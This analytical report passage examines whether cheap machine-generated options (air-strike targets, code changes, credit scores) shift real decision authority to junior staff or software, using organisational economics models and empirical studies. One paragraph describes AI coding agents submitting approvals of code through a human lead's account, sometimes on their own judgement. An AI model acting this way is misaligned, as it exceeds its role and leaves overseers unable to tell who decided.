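# Do Cheap Machine-Generated Options Move Consequential Decisions to Junior Staff?

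## What it means for a decision to move down a hierarchy

Many organisations separate the person who proposes a risky action from the person who approves it. A trader needs clearance for trades above a certain sum, a pilot needs a commander's consent to strike a building, and a programmer needs a colleague's agreement before new code reaches customers. These arrangements work best when proposals are hard to produce, because a senior person then has time to read them.

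Software can now generate targets, police leads, trades and code changes by the hundred. The question is whether this moves consequential decisions from senior people to the junior staff who run the software. Consequential decisions are those in which an error can kill people, take away their liberty or lose large sums of money. A candidate is any action that a person or program proposes for approval. The operator is the junior person who works with the system and handles its candidates first. The approver is the person whose consent the organisation's rules require before anyone acts.

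### One code change and one air strike

A candidate goes through four steps: proposal, screening, approval and execution.

In software, moving a decision "down the hierarchy" often means moving it away from the people with approval rights, whatever their rank. For example, a programmer who fixes a fault in a payment page proposes the fix by opening a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the shared code. Automated tests and a colleague screen it, someone with authority over that part of the code approves it, and then somebody merges it into the shared code. At Google, according to the company's Abseil site, a change that needs more than one approval usually gets a peer's agreement before it goes to the code's owner. Ownership matters more than job title. A tech lead who owns the project can submit a change with one other engineer's agreement, and an intern can submit the same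 change if a suitably qualified owner approves.

Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a strike on an enemy fuel depot would involve several groups. Staff in one part of the force, such as its air command, identify the depot and build a file on it. Intelligence agencies may vet the file to confirm that the depot holds fuel. Other staff then validate the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander of the joint force, or a delegate, approves a ranked list of targets, and a unit carries out the strike.

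Many strikes happen much faster than this. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, draws on years as a Navy lawyer advising US strike cells, the teams that handle targets found during an operation. A strike cell may have only minutes to act. Analysts identify the target, specialists estimate the harm to civilians, and a lawyer advises but has no veto. The decision belongs to the target engagement authority, the commander or delegate entitled to approve that particular strike.

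### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. In the paper's model, a poorly informed boss rubber-stamps the proposals of a better-informed subordinate.

A decision can move down a hierarchy in two ways. The first is delegation, in which formal authority moves and the change is documented, as when a general issues an order that lets a colonel approve strikes. The second is perfunctory approval, in which a superior consents without making the checks that the consent is supposed to certify. If the general keeps signing but stops checking, the colonel who picks the targets has real authority over them, even though the organisation chart is unchanged and the general's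 name is still on the approval.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether this has happened. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead and where AI agents (systems that plan and carry out steps with tools) did much of the programming. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes that entered the main code, excluding routine updates by a bot, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. Some of the approvals that agents submitted this way relayed a decision the lead had made, while in other cases the lead had left the decision to the agent. Approval involves both deciding to accept a change and recording the acceptance, but the company's records captured only the acceptance, not whether the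 lead or an agent had made the decision.

### A queue of 600

Suppose an approver has six hours a day for reviewing and a proper check takes 30 minutes. The approver can check 12 candidates a day. If 600 arrive and the approver looks at all of them that day, each gets 36 seconds. The numbers are illustrative, but a similar problem arises whenever the number of candidates grows and the time needed to check each one stays the same. The organisation has five basic responses, which it can combine.

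| Response | What happens to the 600 | Who gains or keeps real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Limit intake | 12 get a full review; 588 wait or lapse | The approver, and whoever picks the 12 |
| Approve perfunctorily | All 600 get 36 seconds | The operator who selected them, or the machine if the operator did not check either |
| Delegate | 50 reviewers take 12 each | The 50 reviewers |
| Escalate the top 2% | 12 go to the approver; lower ranks or standing rules settle 588 | The approver over the 12, the rule-setter over the dividing line, and operators over whatever they actually check |
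| Automate the checking | Software examines all 600 | The machine and the people who configure it |

Limiting how many options reach a senior person can move part of the decision to whoever makes the shortlist, because picking 12 candidates out of 600 is itself a decision. Similarly, when a draft list holds more targets than the force can strike, US targeting staff draw what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a cut line, an estimate of how far down the list the available resources will stretch. If a program ranked the list, the approver can refuse any target above the line but may never look at those below it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues more generally that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

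Perfunctory approval seems the response most likely to hand power quietly to junior staff, but operators' time is limited too. A single operator with six hours to review 600 candidates also has 36 seconds for each. Ten operators splitting the work would have six minutes per candidate, which might be enough if they know the material well. Without extra people or a faster way of checking, real authority passes through the operator to the software.

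Delegating to 50 reviewers avoids this but costs 50 salaries. It is also the most open form of downward movement, since the organisation has to name the new approvers. But 50 people are unlikely to apply one standard, and an organisation that writes detailed rules to keep them consistent takes back some of the discretion it delegated.

Escalation needs an approval threshold, the level of risk, cost or expected harm above which a higher rank must decide. Under the 2018 doctrine, strikes whose expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Setting the threshold decides who handles many cases at once. It also means the approver can miss unsound candidates even when the ranking is perfect. If 30 of the 600 candidates are unsound, the approver will see at most 12 of them, and the other 18 will go ahead unless somebody lower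 down catches them. The same doctrine makes vetting optional because vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies, so armed forces were already rationing scarce attention in 2018.

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an automated checking product that sends several agents over each pull request, with more agents for larger changes. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. In the company's own use, the agents raised findings on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That last figure measures false alarms, but an approver who has stopped reading the code needs to know how many faults the agents missed. The approver may still keep an important part of the decision. In Anthropic's training page *AI in the PR review loop*, people judge whether a change does what the plan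 intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that when machines generate many candidates, consequential decisions move from senior approvers to junior operators, either because the approvers delegate them or because they approve the operators' choices with little scrutiny. A decision has moved only if the operator could have rejected a candidate and had the time and information to do so. Without that choice, an operator who clicks through 600 candidates has mostly gained work, and possibly blame, rather than authority.

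A rival claim is that authority moves up the hierarchy. Software might handle routine cases, leaving senior staff to concentrate on the most serious ones, or it might show headquarters cases that used to stay in the field.

The decision may also move to rule-setters, the people who choose the thresholds, limits and settings. They may be executives or engineers. As a mild example, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source software projects under pressure from AI-written contributions have adopted policies that generally allow AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. The rule-setter may also sit outside the organisation. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes "stacked delegation", in which a company hands judgement to an AI model whose limits the vendor has already fixed in training. The company can change its instructions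 to the model and its own workflow, but not that training. In experiments with invented business decisions, Park compared an open model before and after the vendor trained it in values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reason to. It is unclear how far this result applies to target lists or trading systems.

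The last rival claim is that authority passes to the machine, meaning that no person effectively controls the individual case. All four claims can be true in one organisation at the same time, as the escalation row of the table suggests. It is usually more useful to ask which cases went where and how much harm those cases could do.

### What would count as evidence

Changed approval rules are the clearest sign that formal authority has moved. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*, the coalition fighting the Islamic State let its task force commander, or the deputy, accept risks to civilians that previously only the head of US Central Command could accept. This moved the decision down the hierarchy but still left it with a very senior officer, and the rule change alone does not establish that a large increase in targets caused the move.

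The rank of the person who decided is often harder to establish. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025. With three of the five coding tools studied, agents started at least 96% of the work, while humans kept almost all the authority to merge. Automated accounts carried out only 54 merges. A human had reviewed the change first in 33 of these. For the other 21, the logs identify the account that performed the merge but not who chose to merge.

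Review time is a more direct test of perfunctory approval, where anyone has measured it. Chung and Hassan note that their data can't distinguish a 30-second approval from a thorough review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or a review by agents alone, but cautions that maintainers may read changes without leaving a trace. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that a human comment doesn't guarantee a review either, since people often use comments to steer the agent instead of examining its code independently. A short review is suspicious only if proper checking would take longer, so a 36-second review is fine if a better tool lets someone verify a candidate in that time.

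Overrides and escalations are partial evidence of who prevails in a disagreement. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and correcting for the proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. A low count could also mean that the candidates were good, or that a boss who could have intervened held back. Approval rates are also ambiguous. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which compares changes meant to make software run faster, found that someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' changes and 53% of the humans'. Many of the humans apparently didn't need this approval, since 61% of the human changes without it were merged anyway, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the unapproved agent changes. The gap in approval rates therefore doesn't necessarily show that reviewers scrutinized the agents' changes more strictly.

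Finally, who was held responsible is an imperfect guide to who made the decision. Aghion and Tirole observe that court findings can reveal real authority indirectly, but they also describe a legal view that superiors should be liable for harm when they had the power to intervene and the subordinate cannot pay. That kind of liability depends on formal authority and ability to pay. Punishing an operator does not prove that the operator was in control either. There is little evidence from software so far. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of where coding workflows record human responsibility, contains no dispute whose outcome depended on a missing record.

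### Separating abundance from urgency and staff cuts

An approver may spend 36 seconds on a candidate because 600 arrived that day, because staff cuts left only seven minutes to review 12, or because a single candidate arrived 36 seconds before the opportunity closed. The approver behaves the same way in each case, but only the first case supports the claim under test.

Urgency can move authority down a hierarchy even when no software is generating options. Huntley explains that when US troops need a strike in self-defence, the highest-ranking person on the ground may receive authority that would otherwise belong to a general. This can happen even when there is only one target. Aghion and Tirole likewise treat overload and urgency as separate reasons for a boss to lose control.

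Staff cuts are harder to document. The only figures at hand come from *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, a March 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, and they deserve caution. It reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm assessment staff by 90% and that Central Command's team was at a third of its former strength. If the figures are right and the workload stayed the same, each remaining member of Central Command's team would have a third of the time for each case, even if no new system had arrived.

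The best comparisons hold staffing and deadlines steady while the number of candidates changes, for instance by following one unit through busy and quiet weeks. Failing that, candidates that could have waited are useful evidence. A fuel depot will normally still be there next week, so urgency is unlikely to explain a 36-second review of one. A quick review of a truck that will drive off within the hour is much weaker evidence that the number of candidates caused the haste, even if a machine found the truck along with 599 others.

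## Theory: when more proposals give subordinates control

Aghion and Tirole modelled how real authority can pass to a subordinate even when both sides act sensibly and follow the rules. Their model has only two people, each of whom chooses how hard to investigate.

### What each side knows

A superior has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for one worth carrying out. At first all the projects look alike to both of them. One project is best for the superior, who would gain B from it, and one is best for the subordinate, who would gain b. At least one is so bad that neither would pick a project blindly. The superior's investigation has probability E of revealing what every project is worth, and the subordinate's has probability e. Raising either probability takes effort.

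There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability E, the superior knows the payoffs and picks their own favourite, whatever the subordinate suggests.
- With probability (1−E)e, only the subordinate knows, and the superior accepts the subordinate's proposal.
- With probability (1−E)(1−e), neither of them knows and nothing happens.

The superior accepts a proposal without understanding it because, on average, it is better than doing nothing. The superior expects to gain αB from the subordinate's favourite project, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their goals agree. In the simplest version, α is the chance that both prefer the same project.

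Many dangerous decisions don't fit this assumption, since a bad proposal can be much worse than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some of the serious options would hurt the superior, even an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules those options out. So an approver with no time to investigate can still demand proof, as long as the proof exists and is quick to check.

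How hard does each side investigate? A superior who learns the payoffs gets B, but one who relies on the subordinate already expects αeB, so learning is worth only the difference. The subordinate's effort pays off only when the superior hasn't found out. This gives two conditions:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

Here g_P and g_A are the costs of investigating for the superior and the subordinate, and the prime marks the cost of investigating slightly more. Each person investigates less when the other investigates more, because a superior with a diligent subordinate has less need to check, and a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate.

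### One superior, fifty subordinates

When the superior has m subordinates, each with a separate task, the superior's cost depends on total checking across the tasks, so the first condition becomes (1 − αe)B = g_P′(mE). The subordinates' condition stays the same.

Suppose B = b = 1, α = 0.5, the superior's cost is g_P(x) = x², and each subordinate's cost is g_A(e) = e²/2. The subordinates' condition then gives e = 1 − E. Substituting this into the superior's condition gives E = 1/(4m − 1).

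| Subordinates | Superior knows and chooses | Subordinate's proposal decides | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |

The superior of 50 people can still overrule any of them, but almost never knows enough to want to. If the subordinates get half their best payoff from the superior's favourite project, giving them formal authority in this example would raise their share of that best payoff only from 99% to 100%. The two arrangements give subordinates nearly the same control over the outcome and differ mainly in who formally makes the decision.

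These figures assume that the superior spreads attention evenly. Aghion and Tirole note that the superior might instead watch a few subordinates and ignore the rest. With the numbers above, a superior who gave all their attention to one of the 50 would have a 33% chance of understanding that person's case. The other 49 would decide for themselves, and the subordinates' overall share would still be about 99%. An approver who properly reviews one case in 50 can therefore have as little overall control as one who glances at all of them, although the records of their work would look very different.

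### Volume multiplied by checking cost

Aghion and Tirole counted subordinates, not proposals, so applying these results to machine-generated candidates extends their model. The simplest extension is to treat each of 50 candidates as a separate task with its own operator, which makes the arithmetic the same as in the table.

Suppose a better tool makes checking 50 times easier for the superior, so that g_P(x) = x²/50. With 50 candidates, the superior's condition becomes 1 − αe = 2E, as it was with one subordinate. E returns to 33%, and the subordinate's proposal again decides 44% of cases. If the tool makes checking only twice as easy, E is about 1%. Control depends on the number of candidates multiplied by the difficulty of checking, so even a large increase in candidates doesn't shift control if checking gets easier in the same proportion.

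"Cost" here means the burden of checking, which in this example rises with the square of the effort, so it doesn't translate directly into minutes. If each check takes a fiftieth of the time, an approver with a fixed working day can check the same share of 50 times as many cases.

The extension overstates operators' control because it assumes a separate operator for each candidate, whereas one person often handles the whole batch. If a single operator has to investigate all 50, the operator's burden also depends on the total effort, and the subordinates' condition becomes 1 − E = 50e. The superior then understands about 1% of cases, the operator's knowledge determines the decision in 2%, and in the remaining 97% neither of them knows whether the candidate is sound.

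In the original model, nothing happens in those cases. But a program always produces a recommendation, and if someone accepts it anyway, real authority passes to the software, as happened with the lone operator facing 600 candidates.

### Why an organisation might want overload

In the model, overloading superiors can also benefit the firm. Going from one subordinate to 50 raises each subordinate's chance of learning the payoffs from 67% to 99.5%, because subordinates investigate harder when they expect to get their way. Aghion and Tirole call a firm overloaded if one more employee would reduce its profit with everyone's behaviour unchanged. They show that a firm should always hire past that point, because the extra employee also makes the superior busier, which encourages the others to investigate. Subordinates wouldn't believe a superior who simply promised not to check their proposals,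 but they can believe that a superior with too much to do will check less.

This benefit seems unlikely to carry over fully to machine proposals, because it depends on a person working harder when the boss interferes less. An operator might do that, but a target-generating program doesn't search more carefully when a general is too busy to interfere. Giving the machine authority could even lead people to put in less effort. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes a related model in which a firm may withhold authority from an AI, even where the AI performs better, because giving it authority would lead the worker to invest less in their own judgement.

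The argument also fails when everyone already knows which actions are wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of embezzlement and tax evasion, in which more checking makes people behave better. An officer who has to confirm that a building is empty before a strike is arguably closer to a taxpayer than to a manager looking for new projects. With less checking, the officer might just skip the confirmation.

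Whether overload hurts the superior depends largely on α. The table below uses the same cost functions and shows the superior's expected gain in each case, before subtracting the cost of checking. The maximum gain is 1.

| α | One subordinate | 50 subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Overload helps the superior when goals nearly coincide, because the subordinates investigate more and mostly choose what the superior would have chosen. At α = 0.5, the loss is small and the saving in checking effort outweighs it. At α = 0.1, the superior loses most of the value of each case.

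α measures only whether the superior and the subordinate agree with each other. Suppose a commander and an analyst both want as many strikes as possible. Then α is close to 1 and overload costs the commander almost nothing. The people who live near the targets don't appear in the equations at all. The model can show that overload is good for an organisation, but whether it's good for anyone else is a separate question.

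The model also gives a reason to expect the most consequential decisions to move last, because the superior gains more from investigating when B is larger. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to delegate formal authority mainly over decisions that matter little to them, and suggest that a patient superior may build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. This is a problem for the claim that easily generated candidates move consequential decisions downward. The claim could still hold if approvers can't tell which candidates are important without checking them, or if nearly all the candidates are important, as in a list of people to kill.

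### Urgency can do this with a single proposal

Aghion and Tirole treat urgency in a separate version of their model, in which the superior starts investigating only after a proposal arrives. The opportunity expires at a fixed time, so time spent checking reduces its value. If the deadline is short enough, the superior does best to accept the proposal without checking it.

For example, suppose an opportunity produces a steady benefit for as long as it lasts, and the superior needs 30 minutes on average to find out whether the proposal is the best one, with the same chance of success in every minute. Without discounting later benefits, the superior should accept at once if the opportunity lasts less than α/(1−α) × 30 minutes, which is 30 minutes when α is 0.5 and four and a half hours when α is 0.9. A steady benefit fits a product launch better than an air strike, which happens once, but there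 is similar pressure to accept quickly when a target may drive away.

### Whoever writes the summary shapes the decision

A superior with plenty of time can also lose control if the evidence never reaches them. In *Organizations*, first published in the 1950s, March and Simon (1993) describe uncertainty absorption, in which people who see the raw evidence draw conclusions from it and pass on those conclusions instead of the evidence. Their readers can't easily tell what doubts the evidence left open, so the people who summarise it influence the decision without having the authority to make it.

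Suppose an analyst has three reports about a building. Two describe a fuel depot, and one mentions a clinic on the ground floor. If the analyst writes "probable fuel depot", the commander cannot learn about the clinic from that phrase. A program that scores the building 87 out of 100 compresses the evidence further, and even the analyst may never see the report about the clinic. In that case, whoever decided how the program weighs evidence has the influence.

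In the overload model, giving the approver more time restores their control, but if the problem is the summary, more time helps little unless the approver can examine the underlying evidence.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload could make this worse by discouraging subordinates from sharing information that would make the superior's checking easier. A subordinate who already has useful information can pass it up, but a better-informed superior is also more likely to overrule them. Let β be the share of b that the subordinate gets when the superior chooses. The subordinate gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.8, the lone subordinate in the earlier example would share, since e is 67%, but each of the 50 would keep quiet, since e is 99.5%.

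### Sending the hard cases up

In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates and their superior want different things. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys models, beginning with Garicano's own, in which the main difficulty is instead that experts are short of time. Less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and ask an expert for help when they get stuck, so nobody has to review every decision.

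Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a formula for how many workers one expert can support. If each worker solves a share z of problems alone, and each request for help takes a share h of the expert's time, the number of workers n satisfies h × n × (1−z) = 1. If h is 0.1 and workers solve 80% of their problems alone, one expert can support 50 workers.

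Suppose software now brings each worker ten times as many problems. This again extends the model, in which each worker pursues one opportunity at a time. The expert could then support only five workers, unless the workers learned to solve 98% of problems alone or each request took a tenth of the time. As in the overload model, more volume does no harm if the time needed to handle each case falls enough. Here, it also does no harm if junior staff learn to solve enough of the problems alone.

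Whether decisions move up or down therefore depends on what the technology makes easier. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg argue that better communication lets experts handle more tasks and makes the knowledge of less expert workers less useful. That should move decisions up, while a tool that helps workers solve more problems themselves should move them down.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy and compare three cases:

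- **Basic autonomous AI**, which knows about as much as the workers did, takes over routine work. The most knowledgeable experts switch to supporting AI agents, and the best of the former workers move up to help the humans who still do routine work.
- **Advanced autonomous AI**, which knows about as much as the experts did, answers the least knowledgeable workers' questions. Some former experts move down into routine work.
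- **Non-autonomous AI** can only advise. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, though the economy produces less than it would with autonomous AI.

With basic AI, people who used to ask for help end up settling exceptions for others. This is close to the claim that junior staff gain control, but they gain it by changing jobs, whether or not anyone approves proposals carelessly. With advanced AI, the hard cases stop going to senior people, but much of the control may go to the software. A junior employee who can't evaluate the software's answer gains little authority by relying on it instead of on a senior colleague.

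These models assume that workers know when they are stuck. A programmer can see that code has crashed, but an analyst who has mistaken a family home for a weapons store may not notice the error, and then has no reason to ask for help. The models also sort problems by difficulty, not consequence, so a case that looks easy stays with junior staff even if a mistake would be disastrous. An approval threshold based on expected harm is partly meant to fix this.

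Ranking everyone on a single scale of knowledge can mislead too. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people and AI systems that each know things the other doesn't. In this model, hierarchies can also screen problems and combine human and AI knowledge to solve some that neither could solve alone. A human reviewer can be worth having even if the AI knows far more about part of the problem.

Organisations may also redesign their hierarchies. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AI can make a hierarchy with fewer layers the cheapest option, provided that the firm can remove managerial layers without raising its costs. If the firm keeps the same capacity, the remaining managers each have, on average, at least as many subordinates as before, and usually more. The paper doesn't model who has the right to decide, but Aghion and Tirole's results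 suggest that a manager with more subordinates would lose real authority to them unless checking also became easier.

### One approver or two

Organisations often respond to risky proposals by requiring a second signature. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares hierarchies with polyarchies, in which decision-making is decentralised. In the simplest versions, a hierarchy accepts a project only if every approver agrees, while a polyarchy accepts it if any one of them does. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also studies the trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones, and weighs the benefit of more evaluation against its cost.

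Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsound. Each approver accepts 90% of the sound candidates and 20% of the unsound ones, and approvers make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Sound candidates accepted, of 900 | Unsound candidates accepted, of 100 | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 810 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Both of two must agree | 729 | 4 | 1,830 |
| Either of two can approve | 891 | 36 | 1,170 |

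Requiring two approvals cuts the number of unsound acceptances from 20 to 4, but it also rejects 81 more sound candidates and takes 830 more reviews. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For strikes or arrests, a wrong acceptance is usually much worse than a wrong rejection. For small code changes that are easy to undo, the extra delay may do more harm than the faults.

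The second approver helps only by doing a real check. If they accept whatever the first approver accepts, the organisation still accepts 20 unsound candidates, despite 830 extra signatures. If each approver checks less carefully because the other is there, and each accepts half of the unsound candidates, 25 get through, which is worse than the 20 a single careful approver would accept.

Another problem is that a program can resubmit a rejected candidate with almost no effort. If five independent approvers would each reject an unsound candidate 80% of the time, and any one of them can accept it, then submitting it to each in turn gives it a 67% chance of acceptance. An organisation that delegates approval to many junior people should probably keep a record of refusals that all of them can see.

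### Why checking may stay expensive

If the cost of checking fell as quickly as the cost of generating candidates, most of these problems would be manageable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give reasons to think it often won't. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

w × t / S

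where w is the expert's pay, t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to emerge, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler catches some programming errors in milliseconds. A venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound, and is responsible for it all that time. More experienced people can judge sooner, but they also cost more. If doubling someone's experience triples their pay, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

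Unlike the overload model, this gives a reason why candidates are so much harder to check in some fields than in others. A test can show within minutes that a code change breaks a payment page, but a military may never find out who was in a building it destroyed. The same increase in candidates should therefore weaken approvers less in software than in targeting, at least for faults that tests can catch.

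Catalini and colleagues also argue that a company may profit from using unverified work, because the company keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. If so, some approvers will stay overloaded because their employer has little reason to relieve them. Using AI to check AI may not solve the problem either, since both systems can miss the same errors. In the two-approver example, the second approval would then lose the independence that made it valuable.

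Their claim that verification remains the bottleneck depends partly on how they define verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as with an automated test, they count it as ordinary production rather than scarce human work. Human verification can therefore look scarce even while organisations automate a lot of checking. An approver cares about the total time and money it takes to find out whether a candidate is sound, however that work is classified.

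Catalini and colleagues expect automation to remove much of the entry-level work through which people become experts. If they are right, junior staff could gain authority over more decisions while losing the practice that would have taught them to spot a bad one.

### Where the theories disagree

Experimenters have tested Aghion and Tirole's basic model in the laboratory, but there is less research on authority in workplaces that use AI. Espinal Maya reviewed 120 papers on people and technology at work and found only 14 on who has authority to decide. The theories predict different results when an organisation changes one thing at a time.

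| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Overload | With more cases per approver, subordinates investigate harder and superiors overrule them less. In the example, superiors overrule 17% of proposals with one subordinate and 0.25% with 50. |
| Urgency | Approvers accept without checking even when only one candidate is waiting. Longer deadlines restore checking, and smaller batches don't. |
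| Uncertainty absorption | Extra review time changes few decisions, but access to the raw evidence changes many. |
| Knowledge hierarchies | Junior staff settle easy cases and refer hard ones, whatever the stakes. Making it easier to ask an expert moves decisions up. |
| AI in knowledge hierarchies | Basic AI moves some workers into handling exceptions. Advanced AI moves some experts back to routine work. |
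| One or two approvers | A second required approval lowers wrong acceptances and raises wrong rejections, but only if the approvers judge independently. |
| Costly verification | With equal numbers of candidates, organisations use more unchecked work where errors take longer to show. |

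## Statistical studies of firms and a randomised trial in a bank

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, tested the knowledge-hierarchy prediction that problem-solving tools move decisions down and better communication moves them up, using data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The technologies they studied didn't generate large numbers of options, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of having many options. They are relevant to how hard options are to check, because the technologies changed how easily people at different levels could get information.

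### Information tools and communication tools

In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They asked how much each manager could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and assigned tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. Bloom and colleagues then matched the answers to commercial data on each firm's software and networks.

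- **Enterprise resource planning (ERP)** software brings a firm's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one system. Plant managers at firms that used it had more autonomy from head office.
- **Computer-assisted design and manufacturing** software helps workers solve production problems. Where firms used it, workers had more say over their pace and tasks, and plant managers had more direct reports.
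- **Intranets** connect a firm's sites. Plant managers at firms with intranets had less autonomy. Workers also seemed to have less, but that difference could easily be chance.

For plant managers, ERP was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy and an intranet with about 0.19 less, so managers in a firm with both would have about as much autonomy as those in a firm with neither. The number of computers per employee had no clear relationship with autonomy, which makes sense if computers have both effects.

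These are correlations, and firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been keener to buy ERP. To better separate cause from effect, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from the German headquarters of SAP, the leading ERP vendor. Firms nearby were more likely to adopt ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how they divided up decisions. For intranets, they used differences between countries in the price of data lines. Both methods supported the original results, although distance and price predicted adoption less strongly than the researchers would have liked.

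AI could move decisions both down and up within the same organisation. Bloom and colleagues contrast nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, with ambassadors, who once decided matters of war and peace and now take directions from their ministries. An AI system could suggest diagnoses to a nurse, which would tend to move decisions down, and also summarise every nurse's cases for a doctor in another city, which would tend to move them up. A study that records only whether an organisation uses AI could therefore find no average effect even if both effects were large.

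The survey also has trouble measuring real authority. Its highest score meant that the plant manager had complete power over a decision, but the score relied on the manager's own account. The interviewers didn't see what happened when a manager and head office disagreed. A manager who says "I choose the new products" may choose only products that head office likes.

### Credit scores in a Colombian bank

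A randomised trial at a bank gives much better evidence, because it recorded what people did with each case. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) worked with BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose average loan was below $1,300. Most of its customers had no audited accounts, so loan officers collected the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal.

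A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discussed the application. If they couldn't decide, they could send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager. Referrals were expensive because regional managers earned at least four times as much as loan officers. Regional managers also supervised between 15 and 80 offices and had to judge the case without the officer in the room.

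The bank had commissioned a credit score that predicted default from information already in the file. During a four-month pilot in eight branches, a research assistant sat in on the committees and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as its discussion began:

- For 335 applications, the committee saw no score.
- For 563, it saw the score before discussing the application.
- For 523, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind. The committee knew from the start that the score was coming.

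The table combines the two groups with scores.

| Outcome | Without a score | Estimated change with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | +4.6 percentage points |
| Committee referred the case to a regional manager | 4.8% | −2.3 points |
| Committee asked for more information | 6.3% | −1.7 points |
| Time per application | 4.7 minutes | +0.8 minutes |

Referrals to regional managers therefore fell by almost half. The bank issued about as many loans as before, so Paravisini and Schoar conclude that committees were deciding cases that would otherwise have gone to regional managers or to a second meeting of the same committee.

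This is good evidence that a machine's output can move decisions to more junior staff, but the committees' decisions don't look like perfunctory approval. They spent more time on each application when they had a score, even when they saw it at the start and had only one decision to make. The extra time went mainly to the applications that took longest, which were probably the hard ones. Default rates didn't change detectably within the trial. In a separate comparison with eight similar branches, loans from the pilot branches were about 1.2 percentage points less likely to default, although the statistical evidence for that is weak.

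In the group that decided provisionally, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before committees saw the score, and they almost never revised those decisions afterwards. So most of the effect can't have come from new information. Paravisini and Schoar think the score gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. For example, members may have been more willing to commit to a decision when the score could later justify it. The trial can't establish the exact reason, but if this one is right, a score can move decisions to junior staff partly by protecting the people who make them.

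Only 16 of the 335 applications without scores went to a regional manager, and the estimated effect is also small, at about 25 fewer referrals among the 1,086 applications with scores. The true effect may be larger, however. By the third month, committees were deciding about as many applications without scores as with them, apparently because they had learned to work out the score from the file.

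The formal rules stayed the same. Loans above 8 million pesos still went straight to the regional manager. The committee had always been entitled to decide smaller loans, and now it did so more often. Because the committee included the branch manager, decisions in the trial moved from the region to the branch, but not necessarily to the most junior person there. The loan officer may already have had most of the control over who got a loan, since the committees mostly decided how much to lend. Without scores, committees rejected only one of the 298 applications they decided, because officers had screened out weak applicants before the meeting.

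BancaMia gave the score to the committees and kept the flow of applications roughly constant, so the trial tested what happens when checking gets easier for lower-level staff. The result could have been quite different if the bank had used software to find ten times as many applicants, or had sent the scores to regional managers instead.

### Why head office prefers numbers

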